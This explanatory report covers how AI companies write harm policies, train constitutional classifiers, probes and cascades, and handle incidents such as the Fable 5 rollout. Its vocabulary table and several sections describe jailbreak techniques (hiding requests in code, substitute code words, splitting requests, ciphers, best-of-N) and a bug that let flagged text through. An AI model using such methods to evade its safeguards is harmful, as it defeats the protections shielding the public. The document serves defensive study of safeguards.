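# Blocking harmful prompts and responses in deployed language models, and finding lasting fixes after an incident

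## How harmful exchanges are blocked and incidents reviewed

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to what a person types. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft sell access to these models, and a small share of users want something dangerous from them, such as working malware or a recipe for a nerve agent. The companies train their models to refuse such requests. They also use safety classifiers (also called guardrails or filters), which are separate automated systems that check whether a prompt or response breaks the company's written rules, called its policy. Some harmful exchanges get past both defences. The company must respond to such an incident by stopping the harm, working out how the exchange got through, and fixing whatever allowed it.

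### The path of a request

A prompt usually contains more than the user's latest message. Anthropic explains in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* that its checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories. A document written by someone other than the user can therefore trigger the filter.

The classifier checks the prompt first. If it finds a breach of policy, the user gets a notice instead of an answer, and the form of the notice varies. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, the request fails with an error code, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, describes a request that technically succeeds but returns an empty reply with the label "refusal" and usually the area of policy at issue, such as "cyber" or "bio". The developer can then have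 a different, often less capable, Claude model answer, which Anthropic calls fallback.

If the prompt passes, the model starts generating its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most chat products show the text to the user as it is generated, so the response has to be checked before it is complete. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how an early Anthropic system did this. At every token, a classifier estimates how likely the complete response is to be harmful, and the system stops the response once the estimate crosses a set limit. The user may already have seen part of the answer by then, and Anthropic tells developers to discard such partial responses.

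If Azure's filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and the developer has to look for an error note attached to the response to find out. Microsoft has chosen to keep its customers' products working in these cases, even though some responses go unchecked. Anyone investigating why a harmful answer reached a user should rule out this kind of failure early.

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and responses from its most capable models for 30 days, including for many business customers that had arranged for the company to store nothing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that this is because some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for instance, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work, and each variation on its own might look like an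 oddly worded question.

Software does most of the later review. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company summarises individual interactions and then analyses each account's summaries, which can expose an influence operation that no single message would reveal. By default, no Anthropic employee can read a retained conversation, but when an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log that they cannot alter records every access. At Microsoft, authorised employees confirm or correct the classifier's label on flagged material. Action at this stage applies more to the account than to the exchange, and Anthropic may send a warning or, in severe cases, close the account.

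### Refusals and blocks

When a model declines a request, it writes a refusal because its training made that reply likely. A classifier is a separate system that can block an exchange even when the model is halfway through a helpful answer. Users may not notice the difference, but investigators need to, because a failed refusal is a problem with the model's training and a missed block is a problem with the classifier.

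Neither trained refusals nor classifiers work well enough alone. Sharma and colleagues tested a Claude model with jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, using types of attack that were absent from the classifiers' training data. The model blocked 14% of them with trained refusals alone and over 95% with classifiers added. OpenAI has since made trained refusals much more effective. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), its model Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own tests of jailbreaks for hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies tested different attacks on different subjects, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Astra still lets through about one request in twelve in these tests, and an attacker can try again in seconds. OpenAI therefore also keeps classifiers around the model and checks past traffic for abuse.

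The usual argument for layers is the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, which Sharma and colleagues take from James Reason's 1990 work. Every slice has holes, but a stack of slices stops most things as long as the holes do not line up. How well this applies to language models has to be tested, since one clever disguise might fool both the model and the classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides some encouraging evidence, as it found that a classifier working from the model's internal activations and another working from the text appear to pick up different signals. However, this is weaker evidence about a classifier and the model it guards, because the comparison was between two classifiers.

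A company can retrain a classifier from a revised policy without changing the model, so classifiers are quicker to update when a new attack appears. But they are crude, since they mostly either stop an exchange or let it pass. Training the model is better suited to subjects that call for a careful answer. For example, Anthropic worked with ThroughLine, an organisation in online crisis support, on how Claude should respond to people who talk about self-harm, so that it would not simply refuse to engage with them.

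### The working vocabulary

Seven terms recur throughout this work. The examples are invented, except for the tricks in the first and fourth rows, which were used by red-teamers (people a company authorises to attack its safeguards).

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | A way of prompting that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent | A user scatters a forbidden question through a block of computer code and tells the model to reassemble and answer it |
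| Universal jailbreak | One technique that works for most harmful requests in a whole domain | The same wrapper text gets answers to nearly every question about chemical weapons that the user pastes into it |
| False positive | A harmless exchange that the classifier blocks | A toxicology student asks how an antidote works and gets no answer |
| False negative | A harmful exchange that the classifier lets through | A response refers to dangerous reagents as "food flavorings", and the classifier passes it |
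| Threshold | The score above which the system treats an exchange as harmful | With the threshold at 0.8, the system blocks an exchange that scores 0.85 and passes one that scores 0.75 |
| Containment | A quick measure that limits harm before anyone knows the cause | An hour after the first report, engineers block every prompt that contains the attacker's wrapper text |
| Lasting fix | A change that removes the cause of a failure, or blocks the whole class of failure, and that holds up in tests | Engineers retrain the classifier on many versions of the attack and confirm that it catches versions they had held back |

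The companies worry more about universal jailbreaks, which reliably get detailed answers to question after question, than about single prompts that happen to work. Sharma and colleagues reason that an untrained person who wants to make a weapon needs help at many steps and cannot check whether the help is right, so one leaked answer does little for them. A universal jailbreak in effect gives that person a model with no safeguards. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* therefore reports both whether testers found a universal jailbreak and the share of attacks that succeed.

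Lowering the threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also blocks more harmless ones. In several tests, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold to keep blocking at a tolerable level, choosing the score at which the classifier would stop 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges. Anthropic reports that the newer system wrongly refuses 0.05% of harmless queries, or 500 in every million, compared with an extra 3,800 in every million for the previous system. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that "no defenses are perfectly robust", so companies also need a plan for failures.

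### Where the practice comes from

Half of the practice comes from content moderation. Websites that publish what their users write have long removed or labelled posts that break their rules. People who do this work call the field trust and safety, a phrase from the online marketplaces of the late 1990s that social media companies later widened to cover harassment, hate speech and violent extremism. AI companies use the same main tools: a written policy, automated detection backed by human review, and penalties for accounts. Azure's main filter sorts text into hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, at four levels of severity, and a social network might use the same categories. But an AI company has a chance to stop a harmful response before anyone reads it, because its own system writes the response, while a moderator often deals with a post that is already public.

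The methods for handling incidents come from computer security. In November 1988, after a self-copying program called the Morris worm had spread across the early internet, the US defence research agency DARPA directed the creation of a centre in Pittsburgh to coordinate the response to such emergencies. *A Practical Example of Incident Response to a Network Based Attack* (2017) lists the six commonly accepted stages of incident response: preparation, identification, containment, eradication, recovery and lessons learned.

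Preparation means that a company running a language model already has logs, named decision-makers and a way to switch features off when an incident begins. Identification means noticing and confirming that harmful answers are reaching users. Containment stops more of them from reaching users, for example by blocking a known prompt. Eradication removes the cause, such as a gap in what the classifier learned. During recovery, the company restores whatever it switched off. Afterwards, it changes its policy, tests or training based on what went wrong.

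The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used to draw a similar sequence as a loop, with lessons at the end feeding the next round of preparation. NIST's current guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), explains that the loop suited a time when incidents were relatively rare and usually over within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so in the new model staff pass on lessons as soon as they learn them, while the response is still under way. This suits language models well because an attacker whose prompt stops working can reword it the same day.

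### What differs when a language model fails

Microsoft has compared the two kinds of incident from its experience as a responder. In an ordinary security incident, the same input produces the same bad output, so responders can replay what happened, trace the code, find the defect, patch it, and replay the input to prove that the patch works.

A prompt that produces a harmful answer from a language model today may produce a harmless one tomorrow. Much of this variation is by design, because the software usually picks each token partly at random from the likely ones. Answers can still vary when this randomness is turned off. According to LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, this happens because servers process requests from many customers in one batch, and the make-up of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. The resulting rounding differences shift the scores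 in about the fourth decimal place. That is enough to swap two nearly tied tokens, which can change the rest of the answer. A responder therefore learns very little from failing to reproduce a reported answer, and a single successful replay is weak evidence that a repair works.

The cause is also harder to identify. Harmful behaviour can arise from a combination of training data, later adjustments to the model, retrieved documents and the user's words, with no single line of code at fault. Microsoft advises teams to accept that an investigation may narrow the list of contributing factors without isolating one defect. This applies less to the software around the model and its classifiers. When Azure's filter times out and a response goes through unchecked, for example, engineers can trace and patch the fault as they would in other software.

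A gap in a classifier is open to every user at once, and according to Microsoft it can lead to thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first. The severity of an incident depends on more than the number of outputs. Security staff traditionally assess whether an incident exposed data, altered it or took a service down, but these criteria miss harms such as instructions for a weapon. Wrong medical information is also far more serious than a wrong answer to a trivia question, even if the model produced both in the same way.

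Much of traditional incident response still applies to AI systems. Microsoft still recommends putting one person in command, raising alarms early even if some prove false, and stopping the harm before anyone can explain it. The repair is different because it comes in stages. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* allots the first hour to blocking known bad inputs and restricting access, the first 24 hours to covering related variants, and the following days or weeks to changing the classifier or the model itself. Monitoring follows each stage, because passing a test once doesn't verify the repair. Lists of forbidden prompts are meant only for the first hour, since attackers adapt to them. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man adds that containment should be reversible, which makes it easier to act on limited evidence.

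### The order of the work

A company first writes the policy that its classifiers will enforce. It then builds the classifiers, arranges for them to check responses while the model is still writing, and sets the threshold by testing. It also decides whether a blocked user gets a refusal or an answer from a less capable model. When a harmful exchange gets through, staff have to find the failure, rate it and report it, then contain it, investigate it, and make and test a lasting fix. The suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is a case to check these later steps against.

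## Writing the rules for what to block

A classifier needs more detailed rules than "No help with cyberattacks." A bank's security team and a thief might both ask a model to look for weaknesses in the bank's login page, and that rule does not settle which of them should get an answer. Someone has to define what to block in enough detail that software reading one exchange at a time reaches the verdict the company wants. Even experienced teams often struggle with this, according to OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), because it takes expertise in both the subject and AI. Poorly written rules leave gaps, lead to inconsistent enforcement or block far too much.

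### What a usable policy contains

A policy for a classifier looks more like a manual for human moderators than a statement of principle. In its *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI recommends four parts: instructions on what verdict to return, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and does not break the rules, and a few short examples close to the line. OpenAI warns against words such as "generally" and "usually" because they can cause false positives. The policy should state which rule takes precedence when two conflict, and ambiguous cases should go to a person.

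OpenAI's sample policy on spam draws fine distinctions. It prohibits a stranger's "Check out my Shopify course" but allows "HeLLo CLICK here FAST", because clumsy formatting alone doesn't make a message spam. It also gives each item two labels, one for what the text contains and one for what the user is asking for. "Write a sales blast message with 10 links" is labeled as a request for spam, but not as spam itself. The second label is important for language models because a dangerous request can be a polite question with nothing harmful in it.

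The list of what to allow needs as much care as the list of what to block. Sharma and colleagues wrote a constitution (Anthropic's name for such a policy) for chemical weapons that lists purifying restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless. They consider the harmless list essential for limiting needless refusals. Their first prototype, which covered a wider range of weapons, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. An improved version covering the same subjects refused about 1.7%. It had a much longer harmless list, but also new thresholds and more varied training data, so the figures don't measure the effect of the list alone.

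### Anthropic's four cyber categories

Anthropic has published a detailed policy of this kind for Claude Fable 5, the model it released to the public in June 2026. Many security skills are dual use, meaning they help both attackers and defenders. Anthropic therefore sorts requests into four categories by who would benefit from an answer and how much harm it could do.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
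|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a water plant through its control software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a client's network as a hired tester; writing an exploit | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning systems that anyone can reach over the internet; finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
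| Benign use | Debugging; fixing a known flaw; studying logs after an attack | Allow |

Anthropic prohibits requests for help that would benefit attackers far more than defenders. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is a clear example. The prohibition also covers some techniques that security teams regularly use, such as getting past antivirus software, because they can do so much harm and are used so often in real attacks.

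In the high-risk category, a legitimate request and a criminal one can be identical. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its own network, follows the same steps as an intruder. Only the tester has the network owner's permission, but a classifier can't verify that because anyone can claim to have it. Fable 5 therefore blocks this work for everyone. Anthropic offers the same underlying model with looser safeguards, under the name Mythos, to users it has vetted beforehand.

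Low-risk work tends to be defensive, and benign work offers almost no opening for abuse, though some of it sounds alarming. For example, taking malware apart to learn how it works is benign, but debugging or improving it is prohibited. The same malicious file can appear in both kinds of request, so a filter that searched for suspicious words would misclassify many of these requests.

The policy's cyber rules also explicitly exclude scams that involve no malware, cheating in games, and automated solving of CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to keep out bots). Anthropic has separate classifiers for some such topics and doesn't consider others harmful. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the model launched with further classifiers for biology and chemistry, for attempts to copy the model by training on its answers, and for work on building frontier language models. Anthropic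 limited the last of these to a narrow set of tasks, such as designing AI chips, so that most AI developers would never notice it.

### Finding a flaw and building an exploit

A software flaw is a mistake in a program, such as a missing check on what a user types. An exploit is code that uses such a mistake to steal data or take control. Fable 5's rules allow much of the work of looking for flaws but block writing exploits.

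Defenders have to know about a flaw before they can fix it. The security community has long held that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers, and the US government agrees. Attackers also benefit, since they can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or from the patch. Anthropic blocks exploit-writing because it is the step that turns knowledge shared by defenders and attackers into an attack.

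Fable 5's rules had an exception for flaws that other widely available models could not find, because a jailbreak would give an attacker something new if only Fable could find them. Defenders gain from having Fable find flaws that many models can find. This reasoning is sensible, but the rule looks hard to enforce. How difficult a flaw is to find may become clear only once the model has found it, and the flaws covered by the exception change whenever a competitor releases a better model.

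In September 2026, Anthropic adopted a simpler rule for the next version, Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), anyone may use the model to look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write. The classifiers still block the same search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that software companies ship to customers. Attackers often have only the binary, so Anthropic regards searching one as more typical of an attack. Telling source code from a binary should also be much easier for a classifier than judging how rare a flaw is. The rule is still rough, because attackers can read open-source code and some people have innocent reasons to examine a binary.

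### The safety margin

Even with a well-written policy, the classifier cannot judge every request with confidence. Anthropic therefore knowingly blocks some requests that are probably harmless, letting through only those that look very clearly safe. It calls this a safety margin. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

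The margin catches harmful requests that the classifier would otherwise narrowly misjudge. It also limits the harm from weak jailbreaks. If an attacker finds a phrasing that makes any request look slightly more innocent than it is, the requests that start to pass are mostly ones the company thought harmless anyway, rather than ones just over the line into real harm. Anthropic considers the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June 2026 to be minor ones of this kind. A universal jailbreak would get past both the margin and the core rules.

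This protection also interferes with legitimate work. A classifier that Anthropic added at the end of June flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post by paddo (2026), cites a footnote in Anthropic's own results for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cyber safeguards intervened on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

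Some customers can avoid much of the disruption. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for Mythos, and large business customers can scan their code with a separate product that runs on it. The disruption probably falls hardest on people who have neither option, such as a student or a freelance programmer. Anthropic argues that the wide margin let it offer the model's other abilities to everyone, so these people benefit too, but the margin mostly protects other people from attack.

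A company can narrow the margin by accepting more risk or by improving the classifier, and Anthropic says it has improved the classifier. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with cyber blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. Anthropic describes the new safeguards as equally robust. Penetration testing, exploit-writing and most biology research remain blocked.

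### Revising the biology rules

When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, its classifiers blocked nearly every question about biology, almost all of them as a safety margin, and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic's tests had found that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help that they could not find anywhere else. The company was also less sure than with earlier models that Fable 5 could not help create new kinds of weapon.

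Dangerous and beneficial biology are hard to separate. Making a live vaccine means growing the germ it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the broad block as a way to release the model while work on the rules continued. Waiting for a precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. Users found the result exasperating, and one joked that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made" (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

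The revision took several weeks. Anthropic rewrote the constitution to specify in detail which harmless uses to allow, and asked internal and external experts to comment on the changes. It then generated new training data from the revised text, retrained the classifier on that data, and checked that the new version still caught harmful and dual-use material. On 7 August, the company announced that biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85% across its products in testing. Fable 5 could now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology, and give doctors more support with clinical work.

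Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so the model was still of little use for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic considers the same request in these subjects useful to both a drug developer and a weapon maker, and wording the rules more carefully cannot separate the two. The company plans to serve those researchers by vetting them.

The 85% figure measures only how often the classifier steps in, and a filter that had simply become laxer would also produce fewer fallbacks. The announcement doesn't break down the remaining fallbacks into correct blocks and mistakes. It states that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but gives no figure for how many harmful requests the classifier misses, before or after the change. Running both versions on the same harmful requests and publishing the misses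 would fill that gap. Anthropic later published something close to this for its cyber rules, reporting that Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the ceiling on a company test of how many harmful examples they flag.

### Training a classifier from the policy

Anthropic's classifiers learn the policy from examples. Real conversations about making a nerve agent are rare, so Sharma and colleagues had language models write most of the material:

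1. The researchers write the constitution, with its harmful and harmless categories.
2. A model that has had no training to refuse writes requests covering every category, followed by harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals that have slipped in.
3. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. The meaning stays the same, so the labels still hold.
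4. A model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and invents new attacks, including some that unfold over several messages.
5. The researchers add harmless material collected from contractors, which helps to keep false positives down, and train the classifier on the whole collection.

The method varies with the subject. For Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers, Anthropic started with a set of harmful exchanges and added disguised versions and automated attacks. It gave extra weight to long tasks with many steps that the model carries out by itself, because it thinks this is how widespread abuse would happen.

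The classifier relies on patterns in its training examples. If the constitution is unclear about toxicology homework, the model that writes the examples will treat it as either allowed or forbidden, perhaps inconsistently, and the classifier will learn the result. To correct this, the company has to revise the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

### Having a model read the policy

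OpenAI also uses a different method, in which an internal language model called Safety Reasoner receives the written policy and the material to judge, reasons about how the rules apply, and returns a verdict. OpenAI trained it by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced a version that anyone can download and use with their own rules. A games forum could write a policy on posts about cheating and apply it the same day.

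The main attraction of written rules is that they are quick to change, since editing the text changes the filter without new data or retraining. OpenAI uses this when it launches a model, often starting with strict rules and adjusting them as it learns what the real risks are. Anthropic did much the same with biology, but had to retrain its filter. The time saved is limited, though, because someone still has to work out the new rules, consult experts and test the result. Those steps probably took up a good part of the several weeks that Anthropic spent.

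Having a model read and reason about a policy for every exchange takes more computing than running a small trained classifier. In some launches, OpenAI has used as much as 16% of its total computing for safety reasoning. Sharma and colleagues found that their trained classifiers needed less computing than general-purpose models prompted with instructions, and also refused fewer ordinary requests. That comparison is from early 2025, before OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model trained specifically to read policies, so it doesn't show which method is more accurate or needs less computing now. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks.

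Reasoning also takes time, which can keep the user waiting for an answer. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner alongside the conversation so the user sees text without delay. The system can step in later if it finds a problem, but some harmful text may reach the user first.

A policy-reading model can explain its verdict and cite the rule it applied, so a reviewer can see whether a mistake came from the rule or from how the model read it, whereas a trained classifier usually gives only a score. But the amount of policy text in the prompt affects how well the policy-reading model works. OpenAI's early tests suggest that policies of 400 to 600 tokens, roughly a page, work best, and adding more policies to the same prompt lowers accuracy slightly. Anthropic's published cyber categories alone are longer than that. OpenAI's announcement compares accuracy across models but doesn't report how often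 the model gives the same verdict when it judges the same text twice.

A company can combine the methods. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to find conversations about biology or self-harm and has Safety Reasoner judge only those. A policy-reading model can also help test a draft policy. OpenAI suggests giving the draft to gpt-oss-safeguard and checking how the model labels content, which can expose overly broad definitions and unclear examples. A company that plans to train a classifier could find such faults before it generates thousands of training examples from the policy.

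## Building classifiers that detect harmful exchanges

Once a company has a policy and examples to train on, it has to decide what the classifier will read. The classifier could read the prompt, the response, both together, or the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it writes. Anthropic has tried all of these. Its Constitutional Classifiers++ system, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, checks the activations on every exchange and reads the text only when the activations look suspicious. Anthropic reached this design in steps, each of which addressed a problem in the previous one.

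### Separate checks on the prompt and the response

Anthropic's 2025 system had an input classifier, which read the prompt, and an output classifier, which read the response without the prompt. Sharma and colleagues made both by training ordinary language models further on examples generated from the policy. Each classifier was meant to cover the other's weaknesses. If an attacker buried a forbidden question under pages of distracting text, the answer would still look like instructions for a weapon, and the output classifier would stop it. If the attacker asked for the answer in a cipher, the input classifier would block the request.

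The researchers measured what each part contributed, using a sample of prompts from people they had paid to attack an early prototype. A model with no safety training answered about 16% of these prompts in useful detail. This rate was probably low because the attackers had reworded their questions so heavily that even a model that didn't refuse usually failed to give the dangerous answer. Training the model to refuse reduced the rate to 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

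The attackers came from a bounty programme in which about 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours trying to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a technique that worked on all ten. None of the 113 reports it received described one, even when answers needed only half the detail an unguarded model would give. The result is less impressive because this was the prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

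Anthropic traced one reported jailbreak, which had appeared completely successful, to a software error that kept sending text to the user, up to 128 tokens, after the output classifier had correctly flagged the response. Cunningham and colleagues later found that other bugs in the surrounding software could also act as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the system end to end.

Anthropic reports that a bounty programme eventually found one universal jailbreak against the first-generation system. Further testing showed that the system was generally weak against two kinds of attack. Attackers could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, or have the model reply in substitute words that looked innocent without the prompt. In both cases, recognising the harm required connecting the prompt with the response, but neither classifier took both as input.

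Such disguises can make the answers worse. Some of these jailbreaks lowered a model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, from 74% to as low as 32%. An attacker who gets past the filter this way may get instructions that don't work. But other jailbreaks did less damage, and Anthropic takes the variation as a sign that attackers could find disguises that make the answers only slightly worse.

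### Reading the prompt and response together

Anthropic replaced its separate prompt and response classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt that produced it. It checks the prompt first, then each new part of the response, using the whole conversation so far as context. If the prompt sets up code words, the classifier has their definitions when it judges the response.

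Attackers found serious vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier less than half as often as in the older design, and it refused less real traffic (0.038% compared with 0.073%). A filter can become safer just by blocking more, so improving on both measures suggests that missing context had caused the older design both to miss attacks and to refuse harmless requests. For example, a list of poisonous plants looks less alarming when it answers a parent's question about what to keep out of the garden.

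The exchange classifier's drawback was that it needed 50% more computing than the two classifiers it replaced. In the 2025 tests, a pair of classifiers had already added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, so using the exchange classifier on every conversation would have been hard to accept.

### A cheap check before the expensive one

Almost all traffic is harmless, so a company that runs its best classifier on every exchange spends most of the money checking harmless ones. A cascade costs less because a small classifier checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

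Anthropic can set a low threshold for the small classifier to escalate an exchange, because a false alarm only sends the exchange to the larger classifier, and the user usually notices nothing. Anthropic compares this to passing a request up to a manager. The threshold needs to be low because the larger classifier never checks exchanges that the small one doesn't escalate, so it can't correct those misses.

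In the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, about 10% of traffic went to the larger classifier. Attackers found vulnerabilities at almost the same rate as with the single-exchange classifier, and the compute required fell by a factor of 5.4. Much of that reduction came from Anthropic's update to the larger classifier, which alone cut compute to a third. The small classifier still ran on all traffic and now accounted for about 77% of the compute, so any further reduction had to come mainly from there.

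The bounty programme also made the cascade look more robust than it was. No technique from the programme got fully detailed answers to every question, but expert attackers outside it found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and a lot of effort. A company that relies on a bounty alone learns only how its filter performs against the people who enter.

### A probe on the model's activations

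To make the first check cheaper still, Anthropic used work that the main model does anyway. As a language model processes each token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The model uses these numbers to choose what to write next, and normally nothing else does. A probe is a very small classifier that reads them. It multiplies each activation by a weight that it learned in training, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

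p = σ(W · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations at the current token, W is the matching list of weights, and b is a constant. The total inside the brackets is the probe's score, z, which the function σ turns into a probability. A score of 0 gives 50%, 3 gives about 95%, and −3 gives about 5%.

This arithmetic takes very little compute. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate text classifier with four billion parameters (the learned numbers inside a model) needs about eight billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

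In earlier experiments, from 2025, Anthropic pooled the activations from a whole text, for example by averaging them, and the probe gave one verdict on it. A probe that monitors a live conversation has to give a usable score at every token, so Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways.

The first change was to average the probe's scores over the last 16 tokens, because a single token can get a high score by accident. If fifteen tokens score −3 and one scores 10, the average is about −2.2 and the exchange still looks harmless. Harmful text tends to score high for many tokens in a row, which pulls the average up. Much shorter and much longer windows worked less well. In live use, the system keeps a running average that favours recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

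The other change addresses the training labels, which apply to a whole exchange and don't mark where the harm begins. Suppose two conversations open with the same question about lab safety, and one then turns to making a nerve agent. Standard training compares the probe's prediction with the label at every token. During the shared opening, the probe gets identical activations with opposite labels, so its best prediction is 50%, and it would learn to treat harmless questions about lab safety as suspicious.

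Cunningham and colleagues therefore made some tokens count for more than others. Each token's share of the total error depends on how harmful the probe already rates it:

share of token t = exp(z_t / τ) ÷ (sum of exp(z / τ) over all tokens)

This is softmax weighting. The exponential function, exp, grows quickly, so the tokens with the highest scores get most of the weight. The setting τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly those tokens dominate. For example, a harmful exchange might have just three averaged scores: −4 and −4 during the innocent opening, then 3 once the harm begins. Their weights are about 0.1%, 0.1% and 99.8%. The probe can therefore rate the opening as harmless, which it is, with almost no penalty when the exchange later turns harmful.

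In a harmless exchange, the same weighting penalizes false alarms heavily. If the probe gives one stretch a score of 3, that stretch gets nearly all the weight, so the wrong score produces a large penalty. This suits a system in which one flag is enough to cut off the rest of a response. The probe is also penalized when it misses a harmful exchange completely, because the weights always add up to 100%. Most of that penalty falls on the tokens it scored highest.

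The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work was not used in training. With thresholds set to block 0.1% of WildChat conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe. It did better than a text classifier built on a small internal model and almost as well as one about three times that size, built on Claude Haiku 4.5. Removing either training change made the probe worse, as did giving it activations from only some layers.

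The probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the text classifiers did. This is a good reason to use it to select exchanges for closer review, and to use another check to help decide which ones to block.

### Combining the probe with a text classifier

A probe and a text classifier tend to make different mistakes. The text classifier is a language model, so it can work through complicated wording that a probe's simple weighted sum could not. But it has to interpret a disguised request without seeing the main model's activations. The main model has to recover the request's real meaning to answer it, so its activations are likely to reflect that meaning even when the visible text does not. Anthropic also argues that attackers find it much harder to control a model's activations than its output.

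Cunningham and colleagues compared how different classifiers ranked the same attacks and found that a probe and a text classifier agreed less than two text classifiers did. Averaging the probe's score with the text classifier's stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than averaging two text classifiers. However, the attacks were a fixed set that nobody had adapted to defeat a probe. In January 2026, the monthly research review *AI Safety at the Frontier* discussed this work alongside another paper on probes and concluded that combining probes with classifiers can reduce both errors and costs.

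The final system, which Anthropic built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses the probe's score twice. The probe first decides whether to escalate an exchange. If it does, a text classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose the system escalates at a score of 0 and blocks at 1.5. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A user asks for something dangerous in substitute words, and the probe gives the exchange a score of 1.2, which is high enough to escalate but too low to block. The text classifier then gives it 2.6. The final score is 0.55 × 1.2 + 0.45 × 2.6 = 1.83, so the system blocks the exchange. A toxicology student's question might also get 1.2 from the probe, but −1.0 from the text classifier. Its final score is 0.55 × 1.2 − 0.45 × 1.0 = 0.21, so the student gets an answer.

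The exact weights used to combine a probe with a text classifier don't seem to matter much. Cunningham and colleagues tried different weights, and an equal split did nearly as well as the best one.

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system on real Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, recording the system's decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%, so more than 99% of the escalated traffic would have gone through. The 0.05% includes any requests that the system was right to flag, so the rate at which it would refuse harmless requests is somewhat lower.

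### How the four systems compare

Cunningham and colleagues tested each design by paying people to attack it. The attackers had eight forbidden questions and tried to find one technique that would get answers to all of them. A language model graded each answer against a checklist of facts from an unguarded model's answer. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's. An attack that got passing answers to more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability. The top reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the round.

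| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and text classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

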